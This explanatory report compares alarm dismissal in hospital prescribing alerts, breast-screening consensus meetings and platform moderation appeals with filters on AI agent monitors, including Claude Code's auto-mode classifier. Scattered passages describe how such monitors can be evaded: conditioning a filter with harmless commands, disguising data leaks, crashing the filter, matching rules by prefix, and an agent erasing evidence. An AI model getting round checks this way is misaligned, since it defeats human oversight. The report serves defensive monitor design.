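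The trial included 9,887 patients in 2018 and 2019. Those treated under the new alerts received 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, compared with 35.6 for the others. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12%, with a plausible range of 5% to 18%. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* that the trial also found shorter stays in intensive care.

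This result is stronger evidence than a rise in acceptance, because it measures the dangerous prescriptions that patients received. It supports the whole-system hypothesis, but the 12% can't be credited entirely to removing useless alerts. Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before the trial, and in the other four the trial introduced useful ones.

The trial's filter also differs from a reviewer who argues against each alarm, because the researchers decided in advance which combinations deserved a warning. According to Medical Xpress (2024), they have published the lists of high-risk and low-risk combinations for other units to use. Anyone can inspect such a list and object to an entry, which is harder to do with thousands of separate judgements by an AI model.

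### Mixed results and side effects

Removing an alert can change behaviour even when people seem to ignore it. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese university hospital that removed alerts that a drug was powerful and alerts that the hospital would receive less money for a prescription of seven or more drugs. Together, these had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month.

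After the change, the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, so the alert had probably discouraged a few of them. The share of prescriptions for powerful drugs did not jump, and then declined slightly. Takizawa and colleagues saw no harm to patients linked to the change, but they did not measure whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts. That was the purpose of the change, since 55% of the doctors who answered a survey had admitted to sometimes dismissing alerts unread.

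St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis removed unnecessary interaction alerts and linked others to patients' laboratory results. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health site, reports that this cut interaction alerts by 40%. The hospital recorded two patient safety events during the study, but the site doesn't say whether they harmed anyone or how many such events occurred before it.

The Johns Hopkins researchers cite two earlier studies in which reducing alerts did not change the share that doctors accepted. They also describe an analysis of alerts about drugs that can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Limiting the alerts to the drugs most clearly linked to that rhythm would not have made the alerts more precise, and would have missed more than half of the patients at risk.

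Agreeing on which alerts to remove is also hard. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, analysed a month of overrides at a Dutch hospital and interviewed 18 doctors and six pharmacists. They concluded that there were limited opportunities to turn off these alerts safely. A frequently overridden alert may be useless in most cases but vital in a few.

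Making alerts harder to override has risks too. Bell and colleagues describe a trial of an alert that was almost a hard stop for patients prescribed both warfarin and a particular antibiotic. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert delayed treatment for some patients who needed the antibiotic and led doctors to stop warfarin unintentionally in others. A monitor that automatically blocks an AI agent could cause similar harm if it interrupts urgent work.

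Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts. Most found that alerts improved prescribing, but only about ten measured what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the studies did not meet the review's quality criteria. There is even less evidence that removing alerts protects patients, and most of it comes from the Dutch trial.

### Checking whether the patient has tolerated the drug

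A filter that uses evidence about the individual patient can do better than a list of unimportant alerts. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) looked for such evidence in 101,492 allergy alerts from one year at a hospital in Alabama. Doctors had overridden 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned a related drug.

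The alert software compared each order with the allergy list but did not check whether the patient had already taken the drug. In 70% of alerts the patient had, and in 52% the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that hospitals could suppress between 52% and 70% of allergy alerts on these grounds.

The lower figure is much safer. If a patient received the drug only before the allergy entry, that dose may be what caused the reaction. A dose given after the entry is better evidence of tolerance, although the records show only that the patient received it, and a bad reaction could have gone unrecorded. Earlier tolerance also doesn't guarantee that the drug is safe. Poly and colleagues mention a patient who developed a rash after a doctor overrode an alert about vancomycin, an antibiotic, because the patient had taken it before without trouble.

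Doctors' overrides could not have supplied the same information, because a filter can't learn which alarms are false from people who dismiss nearly all of them. Doctors overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had taken the drug before, 98.8% when there was no record of it, and 98.5% when the alert was about a potentially life-threatening reaction.

Masud and colleagues did not switch off any alerts, so the effect of doing so on patients is unknown. Their data also can't give the rule's error rate. They counted an alert as false when the patient had taken the drug before, and the rule would use that same fact to dismiss the alert. A fair test would need some other sign of danger, such as a doctor's review of what happened after each dose.

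An AI monitor could use similar evidence by clearing a command that an agent had already run without damage, but the new command would have to closely match the old one. Auto mode's classifier made some of its mistakes by treating approval of one action as permission for others like it, which resembles assuming that a patient who tolerates one drug will tolerate the whole class. Unlike hospital software, the monitor would also be open to deliberate manipulation, because an attacker could have an agent run harmless commands until the filter cleared a harmful one of the same kind.

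### Dismissed recalls in breast screening

Breast screening has a dismissal role much closer to the ones in AI pipelines, because the people who dismiss the alarm are reviewing someone else's work. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* describes Norway's national programme, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a score of 2 or more, at least two radiologists discuss the case at a consensus meeting and either recall the woman for further tests or dismiss the suspicion. Australia's programme instead sends disagreements to a third, highly experienced reader.

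Radiologists at the Norwegian consensus meetings dismiss more than half of the cases they discuss. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches* gives figures for the programme's first 20 years. Out of every 100,000 examinations, about 7,000 went to consensus and 3,200 led to a recall, so about 3,800 were dismissed. The recalls found 560 cancers.

The pattern is similar in a smaller British record. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, followed 815 women in Northern Ireland whose two screening readers had disagreed. Consensus meetings recalled 312 of them, 40 of whom had cancer, and dismissed the other 503.

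Some of the cases these meetings handle are cancers. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) found that the two readers had disagreed about 57 of 670 cancers detected by a British programme. If the programme had recalled women only when both readers agreed, it would have missed all 57, or 8.5% of the total.

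The design also includes a second reader, who adds alarms because a suspicion from either reader is enough to start a discussion. The meeting then removes some alarms. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, double reading finds more cancers than single reading, and it leads to fewer recalls if a consensus or arbitration meeting follows but more if none does. An AI company could copy this arrangement by adding a second monitor along with a filter, so that the extra alarms make up for some of those the filter wrongly dismisses.

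### Counting the cancers that a panel dismissed

Screening programmes can count wrongful dismissals because a missed cancer is usually diagnosed later. Some missed cancers cause symptoms before the woman's next appointment, and doctors call these interval cancers. Others are found at the next screening, which in Norway comes two years later. Norway's cancer registry runs the programme, so researchers can compare each dismissal with later diagnoses.

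*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that two earlier studies found more interval cancers among women whose cases a meeting had dismissed than among women whom both readers had cleared. So the meetings seem to dismiss some real alarms.

If the Norwegian meetings had dismissed a tenth of the cancers that reached them, about 62 of the 3,800 dismissed women would have had cancer, or 16 in 1,000. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* gives an interval cancer rate of 1.8 in 1,000 across the whole programme for 2017 to 2021. Interval cancers would therefore have to be about nine times as common among dismissed women as in the programme overall, or somewhat less if the 62 included cancers found at the next screening.

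A later cancer does not always mean that a recall was wrongly dismissed. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* notes that some cancers develop after the examination and leave no sign on it, so someone has to review the old images to check whether a sign was there. Radiologists who know about an interval cancer can see it on the earlier mammogram in 20% to 25% of cases. Knowing about the cancer makes a faint sign easier to spot, so this share may overstate how many the original readers should have caught.

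Women whose recalls were dismissed may also have a higher underlying risk of cancer. Women who were recalled and then cleared by further tests later have more cancers than average, even though their alarms were investigated. A fair estimate of the harm done by dismissal would compare the dismissed women with this group as well as with women whom both readers cleared.

The same method would work for some dangers from AI agents. If a filter dismisses an alarm about an agent deleting someone's branch, the branch's owner will probably notice and complain, and the company can trace the deletion back to the alarm. But the company may never discover that data was stolen, and an agent that evades monitoring may also remove the evidence. For those dangers, a lack of later reports is weak evidence that the filter works, and a company would have to investigate a sample of dismissed alarms itself.

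Screening error rates are also likely to be more stable than those of an AI filter. Cancers don't become harder to see because a panel has dismissed similar ones, but an attacker who discovers which excuse gets past a filter can use it repeatedly. A filter that wrongly dismissed 2% of real alarms last year could therefore dismiss far more this year, even if nobody has changed it.

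## Content-moderation records: appeals and relaxed enforcement

Online platforms hear about false alarms, the posts they removed by mistake, because the people who wrote them complain. They hear much less about misses, the harmful posts they left up, and find out about them less reliably than cancer screening programmes find out about theirs.

### From removal to reinstatement

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how Facebook moderates posts. The Digital Services Act is an EU law that requires large platforms to publish such reports and gives users the right to contest moderation decisions. Meta's software compares each post with material the company has already banned, and AI classifiers estimate how likely the post is to break a rule. A classifier can leave the post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Users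 can also report posts. Reviewers start with the cases that are most severe, are spreading fastest or are most likely to break a rule.

If Meta removes a post, its author can ask for another review. Half of these requests are settled within an hour. An author who loses may be able to appeal to the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its decisions. In the EU, the author can also go to an out-of-court dispute body, usually for free, but Meta doesn't have to follow that body's decision.

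In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million posts, comments and other ordinary items from Facebook in the EU, 81% of them automatically. It received 2.25 million complaints about removals and restored 786,034 items. For Instagram, Meta (2025) reports 14.3 million removals, 1.49 million complaints and 559,393 restored items. So about 35% of complaints on Facebook and 37% on Instagram succeeded.

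Other platforms also reverse many of the decisions users contest. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users have appealed since the Digital Services Act took effect. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that they reversed 39% of 45.3 million appealed decisions. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

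These appeals can correct only false alarms, because people have a reason to object when their posts are removed but not when their threats are left up. The target of a threat may never see it, or may not know they can complain.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The 35% error rate applies only to the one in ten Facebook removals that users contested. The rate for all removals may be different, because users probably complained more often when they had a good case. The complaint records are consistent with any overall rate from about 3%, if all the uncontested removals were right, to about 94%, if they were all wrong.

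Facebook's figures for different rules show that the reversal rate can be misleading. The percentages below, calculated from Meta's counts, are approximate because some complaints concern removals from an earlier period.

| Reason for removal | Removals contested | Complaints that succeeded | Removals reversed after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity | 13.7% | 55% | 7.6% |
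| Spam | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Bullying and harassment | 23.0% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 21.4% | 12% | 2.5% |

Appeals against cybersecurity removals succeeded eight times as often as appeals against hateful-conduct removals. Meta still reversed the same share of removals in both categories, because people were much more likely to appeal when Meta removed their posts for hateful conduct.

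TikTok's figures differ in the same way. It reversed 46% of the decisions that EU users contested, but says it restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed worldwide between October and December 2025. How a platform treats complaints may also affect who makes them. Maynard counts about 1.5 million suspensions at YouTube in six months for complaints that YouTube considered clearly unfounded.

The share of all removals that a platform later reverses is a better measure, but it is still not an error rate. Meta puts it at 4.1% for automated actions on Facebook and Instagram combined, and warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". For ordinary posts on Facebook, the share ranges from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. It may be higher in Maltese because the classifiers are worse at the language or because its speakers complain more.

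Meta has since begun to estimate the precision of its removals, meaning the share that were correct. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision worldwide at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. If 10% of Facebook's EU removals in the first half of 2025 were wrong, Meta wrongly removed about 2.4 million items, roughly three times as many as it restored after complaints.

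The EU also requires large platforms to report their catch rates. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for automated moderation in the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a catch rate of 52%, and Instagram reported 97% and 73%. If Facebook's figures are right, its software missed almost half of the posts it should have caught, although users' reports may have led Meta to some of them.

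These figures come from the platforms themselves and may not be comparable. YouTube reported a catch rate of 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for adverts, so it probably calculated the first figure in an unusual way. Trujillo and colleagues also found that X reported 388,095 actions in response to users' notices but entered none of them in the EU's public database.

### Complaints about posts left up

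The Digital Services Act also gives rights to people who report posts. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that users can contest a platform's decision to reject their notice of illegal content. Meta also accepts such complaints about its own rules. This right is the counterpart to a dismissal role because it lets someone argue that the platform wrongly dismissed an alarm.

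The next table compares the two kinds of complaint. The figures for the blogging site Tumblr come from Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* and leave out duplicate and invalid appeals.

| Platform | Complaints about removals | Succeeded | Complaints about posts left up | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2,253,559 | 35% | 1,942,363 | 10% |
| Instagram | 1,494,708 | 37% | 514,515 | 8% |
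| Tumblr | 7,423 | 47% | 9 | 1 of 9 |

On Facebook, users complained about posts left up almost as often as about removals, which means many users notice such posts and object. But these complaints succeeded much less often. After complaints, Meta restored four posts for every one it took down on Facebook, and fourteen for every one on Instagram.

Complaints about posts left up might fail more often because people report things they merely dislike, or because Meta is reluctant to reverse its decisions. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) offers some evidence. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported 301 posts to five platforms between April 2024 and July 2025, all of which its lawyers had judged very likely to be illegal.

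The platforms removed 44% of the posts after a first report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. HateAid made 134 complaints about posts that stayed up. In 2024, 24% of them succeeded, but in 2025 only 7.2% did. Even after HateAid tried every remedy, including going to out-of-court bodies, only 57% of the posts had come down. So complaints can fail even when the case for removal is strong. But the sample was small and hand-picked, and the platforms' lawyers might have disagreed about some of the posts.

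HateAid also found that reporting a threat on Facebook took five clicks if the user called it a breach of the platform's rules, but at least 15 if the user called it illegal. TikTok's replies had no reference numbers, so users who had reported several posts could not tell which one a reply concerned.

### What outside bodies decide

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes brought to the centre, an out-of-court body. Where the centre could review the post, it disagreed with 52% of the platforms' removals and 63% of their decisions to leave a post up. It received nearly 5,000 eligible disputes about posts left up and around 2,000 about removed posts.

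Organisations that look for harmful posts are one reason for this. Three groups that campaign against hate speech or promote online safety and media diversity brought more than 1,000 of the disputes that the centre reviewed, and won 68% of them. These groups partly make up for the lack of individual complaints, but they choose which posts to contest, so their success rate, like the one for removals, is not an error rate. Results also varied by subject, with the centre disagreeing with the platform in 70% of disputes about posts reported as hate speech but only 31% of those about misinformation.

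Users win many cases at these bodies without a finding on whether the platform was right. If a platform doesn't supply the disputed post, Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default, and 72% of its decisions were defaults. Users won 88% of all its decisions but 59% of those in which it saw the post. The same caution applies to Maynard's finding that dispute bodies decided against the largest platforms 85.5% of the time. At another body, User Rights, platforms lost 84.4% of all concluded cases and 72.1% of those that received a full legal review, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues.

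Few disputes reach an out-of-court body, and a user who wins there may see no change. Maynard counts 14,989 in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. In the three groups' disputes, Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful of cases in which platforms had acted on its decisions.

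The Oversight Board also tries to change Meta's general practices. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations and promised to carry out, or explore whether it could carry out, 80% of them, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A rule change can affect far more posts than a successful appeal, but the number of recommendations doesn't measure how often Meta makes mistakes.

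### How learning from appeals makes a classifier lenient

A platform that uses appeals to improve its classifier may cause it to miss more harmful posts. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts a month, 1,000 of them harmful. Its classifier has a *d*′ of 2.5 and at first removes 8% of the harmless posts. One in three people whose harmless post is removed appeals and wins.

Each month, the platform retrains the classifier only on successful appeals. Every new example is labelled harmless, so the classifier becomes less likely to remove similar posts. Assume that each round of training halves the number of harmless posts the classifier removes and leaves *d*′ unchanged.

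| Month | Harmless posts removed | Successful appeals | Precision | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 240 | 55% | 137 |
| 2 | 360 | 120 | 68% | 227 |
| 3 | 180 | 60 | 79% | 328 |
| 4 | 90 | 30 | 86% | 431 |

The platform sees successful appeals fall by seven eighths and, if it measures precision, sees that rise too. Meanwhile, misses more than triple. If the two errors are equally bad, the first two rounds of training are a net improvement, but the third makes things worse. The platform can't tell from appeals when to stop, because they halve every month. Appeals also can't bring the threshold back down, because nobody appeals when their own harmful post stays up.

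Retraining could also make a classifier better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones if the appealed posts had something in common. Appeals Centre Europe decided one case in which Facebook had removed an artistic nude even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. A classifier that learned from such appeals to recognise blurring could remove fewer harmless photos without missing more harmful ones.

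Research on language models gives some support to the idea that one-sided examples cause leniency. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which two models labelled text as abusive too rarely. The researchers linked this to mostly non-abusive training data. Two other models, trained to be cautious, applied the label too often.

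Meta uses appeals alongside other sources of feedback. Its classifiers learn from the labels that human reviewers give to posts that break the rules. After launching a classifier, Meta monitors how many posts it acts on, how many users appeal and how many of them win. Unusual numbers may prompt an investigation. A sudden rise in false alarms would show up in all three figures, but a rise in misses could show up only as fewer actions and appeals, which might look like an improvement. Meta also audits random samples of its classifiers' decisions, which could reveal misses if the samples include posts that the classifiers left alone.

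Successful complaints from people who reported posts would provide some of the missing examples. Facebook would have about one for every four successful appeals by authors. A company that retrained an AI agent's monitor on users' complaints about blocked commands would have a similar shortage.

### Meta's change in January 2025

In January 2025, Meta began requiring more evidence before removing posts in many categories. It also cut back on "proactive enforcement", its term for looking for violations before anyone reports them. These changes are an imperfect natural experiment in accepting more missed violations to avoid false alarms.

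Meta's first results were favourable. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States while the prevalence of violating content was "largely unchanged for most problem areas". By the next quarter, mistakes had fallen by more than 75%, according to *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta measures prevalence as the share of views that go to posts that break its rules, so widely seen posts count for more.

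There were exceptions even in the first quarter. The digital-rights organisation SMEX quotes Meta's figures for Facebook, where bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose more, and later reports show that it kept changing.

| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|
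| Before the change | 0.06–0.07% of views |
| January to March 2025 | about 0.09% |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |

The last figure is about three times the first, but the higher threshold may not have caused most of the increase. Meta says the rise in the third quarter of 2025, like a rise in bullying on Facebook, was largely due to new training and procedures for its reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples Meta uses to estimate prevalence. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* attributes the rise in 2026 to real-world events. Violent content also rose by about the same amount on Instagram over the same months.

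The fall at the end of 2025 is more informative because Meta attributes it to adjustments to the software that detects violent content. If that is right, changing the detection settings cut violent posts' share of views by about a fifth in one quarter, and cutting back on detection earlier in the year probably raised that share.

### How critics read the results

Critics object that a platform can reduce mistaken removals just by removing less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta took down less content in the first quarter. The trade news site Social Media Today says that removing less inevitably leads to fewer mistakes, but that more harmful posts will get through. In the example of the retrained classifier, removals of harmless posts fall by half after one month, while missed harmful posts rise by two thirds.

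A rise in precision would be somewhat better evidence that Meta's decisions had improved, although a higher threshold can also raise precision. But Meta first published precision for the third quarter of 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

Meta bases prevalence on a separate sample of posts that reviewers label, not on the posts it catches. This weakens SMEX's argument that small increases in prevalence may hide larger ones because a system that looks for fewer violations finds fewer. But Meta also narrowed its rules in January 2025, so some posts that once counted as violations no longer do. Prevalence could therefore stay the same even if people saw more of what the old rules banned.

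A higher threshold seems most likely to cause misses in bullying cases. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* explains that software has more trouble finding bullying because it is so personal, and that the company also relies on people to report it. In the first half of 2025, software made only 15% of Facebook's bullying removals in the EU, compared with 99% of its spam removals. Social Media Today reports that after the change, Meta acted on much less bullying and found a smaller share of it before users reported it. This could mean that Meta missed more bullying or stopped removing harmless arguments between friends.

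Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a study of comments aimed at members of the US Congress. Violent threats rose from 1,800 before the change to 7,600 after it, hateful comments from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900. These increases are compatible with Meta's nearly stable averages, because abuse of a few hundred politicians is a tiny share of what people see on Facebook. But the counts would also rise if politicians received more comments of every kind, which is plausible at the start of a new presidency.

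### What else changed

Meta raised the threshold, narrowed the rules and reduced its search for violations at about the same time, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate. It also introduced Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts. Later, it changed how its reviewers label samples and began using AI to help measure prevalence, and in late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. The early figures for mistakes cover only the United States, while the prevalence figures cover a whole platform, so an increase in harmful posts in one country could be hard to see in them.

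HateAid's test is useful because it includes platforms that Meta doesn't own. On Facebook, the share of illegal posts removed after a first report fell from 65% in 2024 to 41% in 2025. Over the same period, it rose from 26% to 46% on TikTok and stayed at about 67% on X. HateAid also found posts that stayed up in 2025 although Facebook or Instagram had removed similar ones the year before. These findings point to something specific to Meta, although the share removed after a first report on Instagram rose from 29% to 40%.

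The success rate of complaints about posts left up fell from 37.5% to 6% on Facebook and from 33% to zero on Instagram. But it also fell from 19% to zero on TikTok, which had not adopted Meta's policy. It is unclear how much of the policy applied in Europe. In a report updated in June 2026, Meta (2026) said it was still evaluating whether to apply the practices it had announced in January 2025 to its services there.

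## How to set and check the balance

A company can avoid the uncertainty around Meta's changes by deciding, before it adds a dismissal role, what that role may dismiss and how to count the real alarms the role wrongly dismisses.

### What happens to a dismissed alarm

The simplest safeguard is to move alarms that the filter judges harmless to the back of the queue instead of deleting them. In the example with 100,000 actions, the filter judges about 9,000 of the 10,085 alarms harmless, and 9.5 of those are real. With the reordered queue, staff who can read 1,085 alarms still find the same 85.5 dangers, and they can spend any spare time on the rest.

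Checking the demoted alarms would turn up little, because only about one in 950 is real. The larger benefit of keeping them is that when a colleague reports a missing branch, someone can look up the alarm and see why the filter demoted it. Reordering only suits alarms that can wait, though. An agent that needs permission to run a command can't continue while its alarm waits at the back of the queue.

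Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a ranking of this kind in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*. They studied 510 alarms about AI agents, from four combinations of a monitor and a set of test logs. In each combination, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false. The monitors gave real and false alarms overlapping scores, so no cutoff could separate them.

Their method learns from 40 known safe logs per combination and a larger set of unlabelled alarms. The monitor had accepted all of these known safe logs, so they differ from the safe logs it wrongly flagged. The method corrects for this difference by shifting the safe examples towards the alarms, then combines rankings from several models. A person first reviews the alarms that are probably false, and every alarm stays in force until it is reviewed.

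| Front of the queue | Alarms | False alarms, by the monitor's score | False alarms, by the new ranking | Real alarms, by the new ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 27 | 12 | 22.7 | 4.3 |
| First 10% | 52 | 24 | 37 | 15 |
| First 20% | 104 | 50 | 65 | 39 |

The figures for the new ranking are averages of three runs. A random order would have put about 13, 24 and 49 false alarms in the same places, so the monitor's own score was useless for this purpose. The new ranking was clearly better, but not good enough to justify deleting alarms, because deleting the first 20% would have removed 39 real alarms along with 65 false ones.

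In a second test, on 4,054 other alarms, deleting even the first 5% of the ranking would have been unsafe. Only 638 of these alarms were false, and the first 5% held 94 false alarms and about 110 real ones. A company could have chosen this cutoff because 84% of the alarms at the front of the ranking in the first set were false, and then deleted more real alarms than false ones in the second.

Another option is to pass on every alarm with an estimate of how likely it is to be false. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes a hospital system that calculates this probability from the patient's condition and sensors. It can add the result to the notification, and caregivers then choose which alarm to answer first. The label doesn't reduce the number of alarms. If staff learn to skip every alarm labelled "probably false", the label will in effect filter alarms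 at a threshold nobody chose.

A company can also let the role propose dismissals but not carry them out. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers this for its security alerts. According to *Delegated alert dismissal for code scanning and secret scanning* (2025), a developer who wants to dismiss an alert has to explain why, and a security manager or the organisation's owner has to agree. If they refuse, the alert stays open, and the audit log records the whole exchange.

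GitHub's *Enabling delegated alert dismissal for secret scanning* warns that requiring a second person to approve dismissals can cause friction, and that a company needs enough managers to review the requests, which expire after a week. In the example, reviewing 9,000 requests would be nearly as much work as reviewing the original 10,085 alarms. Approval by a second person is therefore practical only for the few kinds of alarm where a miss would be very harmful.

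### Alarms that no argument can dismiss

Under the cost rule, the example filter's dismissals are justified only if a miss is less than about 950 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss would be far worse than that, the filter should not dismiss the alarm unless there is evidence that it performs much better on alarms of that kind.

Claude Code's auto mode has two levels of rule for this, which Anthropic calls "hard deny" and "soft deny". The classifier should block anything under a hard-deny rule whatever the user has said, and the built-in hard-deny rule covers sending data outside the organisation. Soft-deny rules cover destructive actions such as a force-push, and the user can override them by asking for the exact action. "Force-push this branch" counts as permission, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

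A hard-deny rule also blocks users with a legitimate reason for the action, who then have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. In medicine, where the action may be urgent, a block can do much more harm. The near hard stop on warfarin and an antibiotic, described earlier, delayed treatment for four patients who Bell and colleagues say needed it immediately. When a category of alarm can't be dismissed by argument, users still need a quick way to reach a person who can approve an exception.

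These rules also work only if the classifier correctly identifies the action. A hard-deny rule is a sentence that a language model interprets, so a data leak disguised as a routine upload could get past it. Claude Code also has fixed rules that apply before the classifier runs. No argument can affect those, but they match the text of a command. Anthropic notes that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" doesn't catch the same command with an extra option in the middle. A company that wants a firm boundary could use both kinds of rule, since they fail on different cases.

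Reasons to exempt a category from dismissal include its severity and the filter's poor accuracy in judging it. *QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) used a language model to review alarms from Semgrep, a security scanner, on the same collection of small Java programs that Xiong and Zhang used. The filter dismissed 496 of 560 false alarms and only 40 of 1,273 real ones.

The published rates for each kind of flaw imply that about 33 of those 40 were trust boundary violations, in which a program mixes trusted and untrusted data. If the filter had skipped that category, the pipeline would have kept those 33 real alarms along with 26 more false ones. That is a very good trade, but a company would need to confirm it on new cases, because the category was chosen after the results were known.

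Xiong and Zhang's filter also did badly on trust boundary violations. But it dismissed most real weak-cryptography flaws, while the QASecClaw filter dismissed only one of 130. A company therefore can't copy its list of exempt categories from someone else's filter. It has to test its own filter, and retest it when the underlying model changes.

### Evidence that someone can check

For alarms that the role may dismiss, a company can limit which reasons count. Software suppliers have a scheme like this for security warnings. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, scanners raise alarms about every product that seems to contain it, and many of those products are safe. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency, recommends five standard reasons for saying that a product is not affected:

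- The component is not in the product.
- The component is there, but the faulty code is not.
- The faulty code never runs.
- An attacker can't control the faulty code.
- The product already has a protection that prevents the attack.

Each reason is a claim that someone could disprove, unlike "this is probably harmless". Anyone with the product can look for the component, but CISA says the last two reasons need expert analysis. CISA also stresses that these are only assertions, which the customer may reject, and that they cover known flaws one at a time. An attacker who combines several flaws may reach code that seemed unreachable.

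A dismissal role for AI agents could have a similar list. For the branch deletion, acceptable reasons might be that the main project already contains every change on the branch, or that the user named the branch. "The user wanted a tidy project" would not be on the list. A program could check the first reason in the project's history and the second in the user's messages, without relying on the agent's account, and the alarm would stand if neither reason held.

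Who can supply the evidence also matters. Auto mode's classifier ignores exceptions to its rules in a project's own settings files, because anyone who contributed to the project could add one that permits their attack.

With a strict list of reasons for dismissing alarms, some false alarms will stay because nobody can prove them false. But standard reasons make mistakes easier to trace. If the company finds that one reason led to a wrongful dismissal, it can pull up every other alarm the role dismissed for that reason.

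For disputes that don't fit a list, the company can add an advocate that argues the alarm is real, much like the agent that rescued the colour-library flaw in Agarwal's search. An advocate adds at least one model call per alarm and will probably rescue some false alarms too, so it makes most sense when the role is about to dismiss an alarm about something that could do serious harm.

### When the filter gives no answer

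AI filters sometimes fail to give an answer because the request times out, the network drops, or the reply is garbled. The pipeline then has to either dismiss or uphold the alarm, and upholding it is safer.

QASecClaw sends the model 15 files at a time and keeps every alarm in a batch if the reply is missing or unreadable. Ameen and colleagues report that 10 to 15 of roughly 122 batches failed, mostly because of network problems. Up to 225 files therefore went unfiltered, and some of the 64 remaining false alarms may have come from them. Ameen and colleagues call the policy of keeping these alarms "fail-open", although engineers often use that term for a safeguard that lets everything through when it breaks.

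Claude Code has the equivalent rule for actions. According to Anthropic, it denies an action if the classifier's verdict doesn't arrive. Without such a rule, an attacker with no convincing excuse could still get an alarm dismissed by crashing the filter, perhaps with a file too long for it to read.

Because the rule lets an alarm stand when the filter gives no answer, filter failures add to the workload. If the example filter failed on 10% of its alarms, about 900 that it would have dismissed would return to the queue, nearly doubling it. Retrying the filter when it fails would avoid much of this. A company should also count these failures separately, because they don't show how well the filter judges alarms.

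### Setting the threshold

Many filters produce a score, and the company has to choose the threshold below which the filter dismisses an alarm. It can try different thresholds on past cases and pick one with an acceptable error rate. However, the chosen threshold tends to have a lower error rate on those cases than it will on new ones, partly because of luck.

Conformal risk control corrects for that luck. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used it in a system called CRC Monitor, which checks a language model's output as the model writes it. A second model scores the output for safety after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as a score falls below the threshold. To set the threshold, Schirmer and colleagues take a set of cases with known answers and choose the most sensitive setting for which

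(false alarms + 1) / (safe cases + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

The added ones are the correction. They act as if the next safe case will be a false alarm.

The same method can limit misses, which is more useful for a dismissal role. The company would collect alarms it knows to be real and choose a threshold for which

(real alarms dismissed + 1) / (real alarms tested + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

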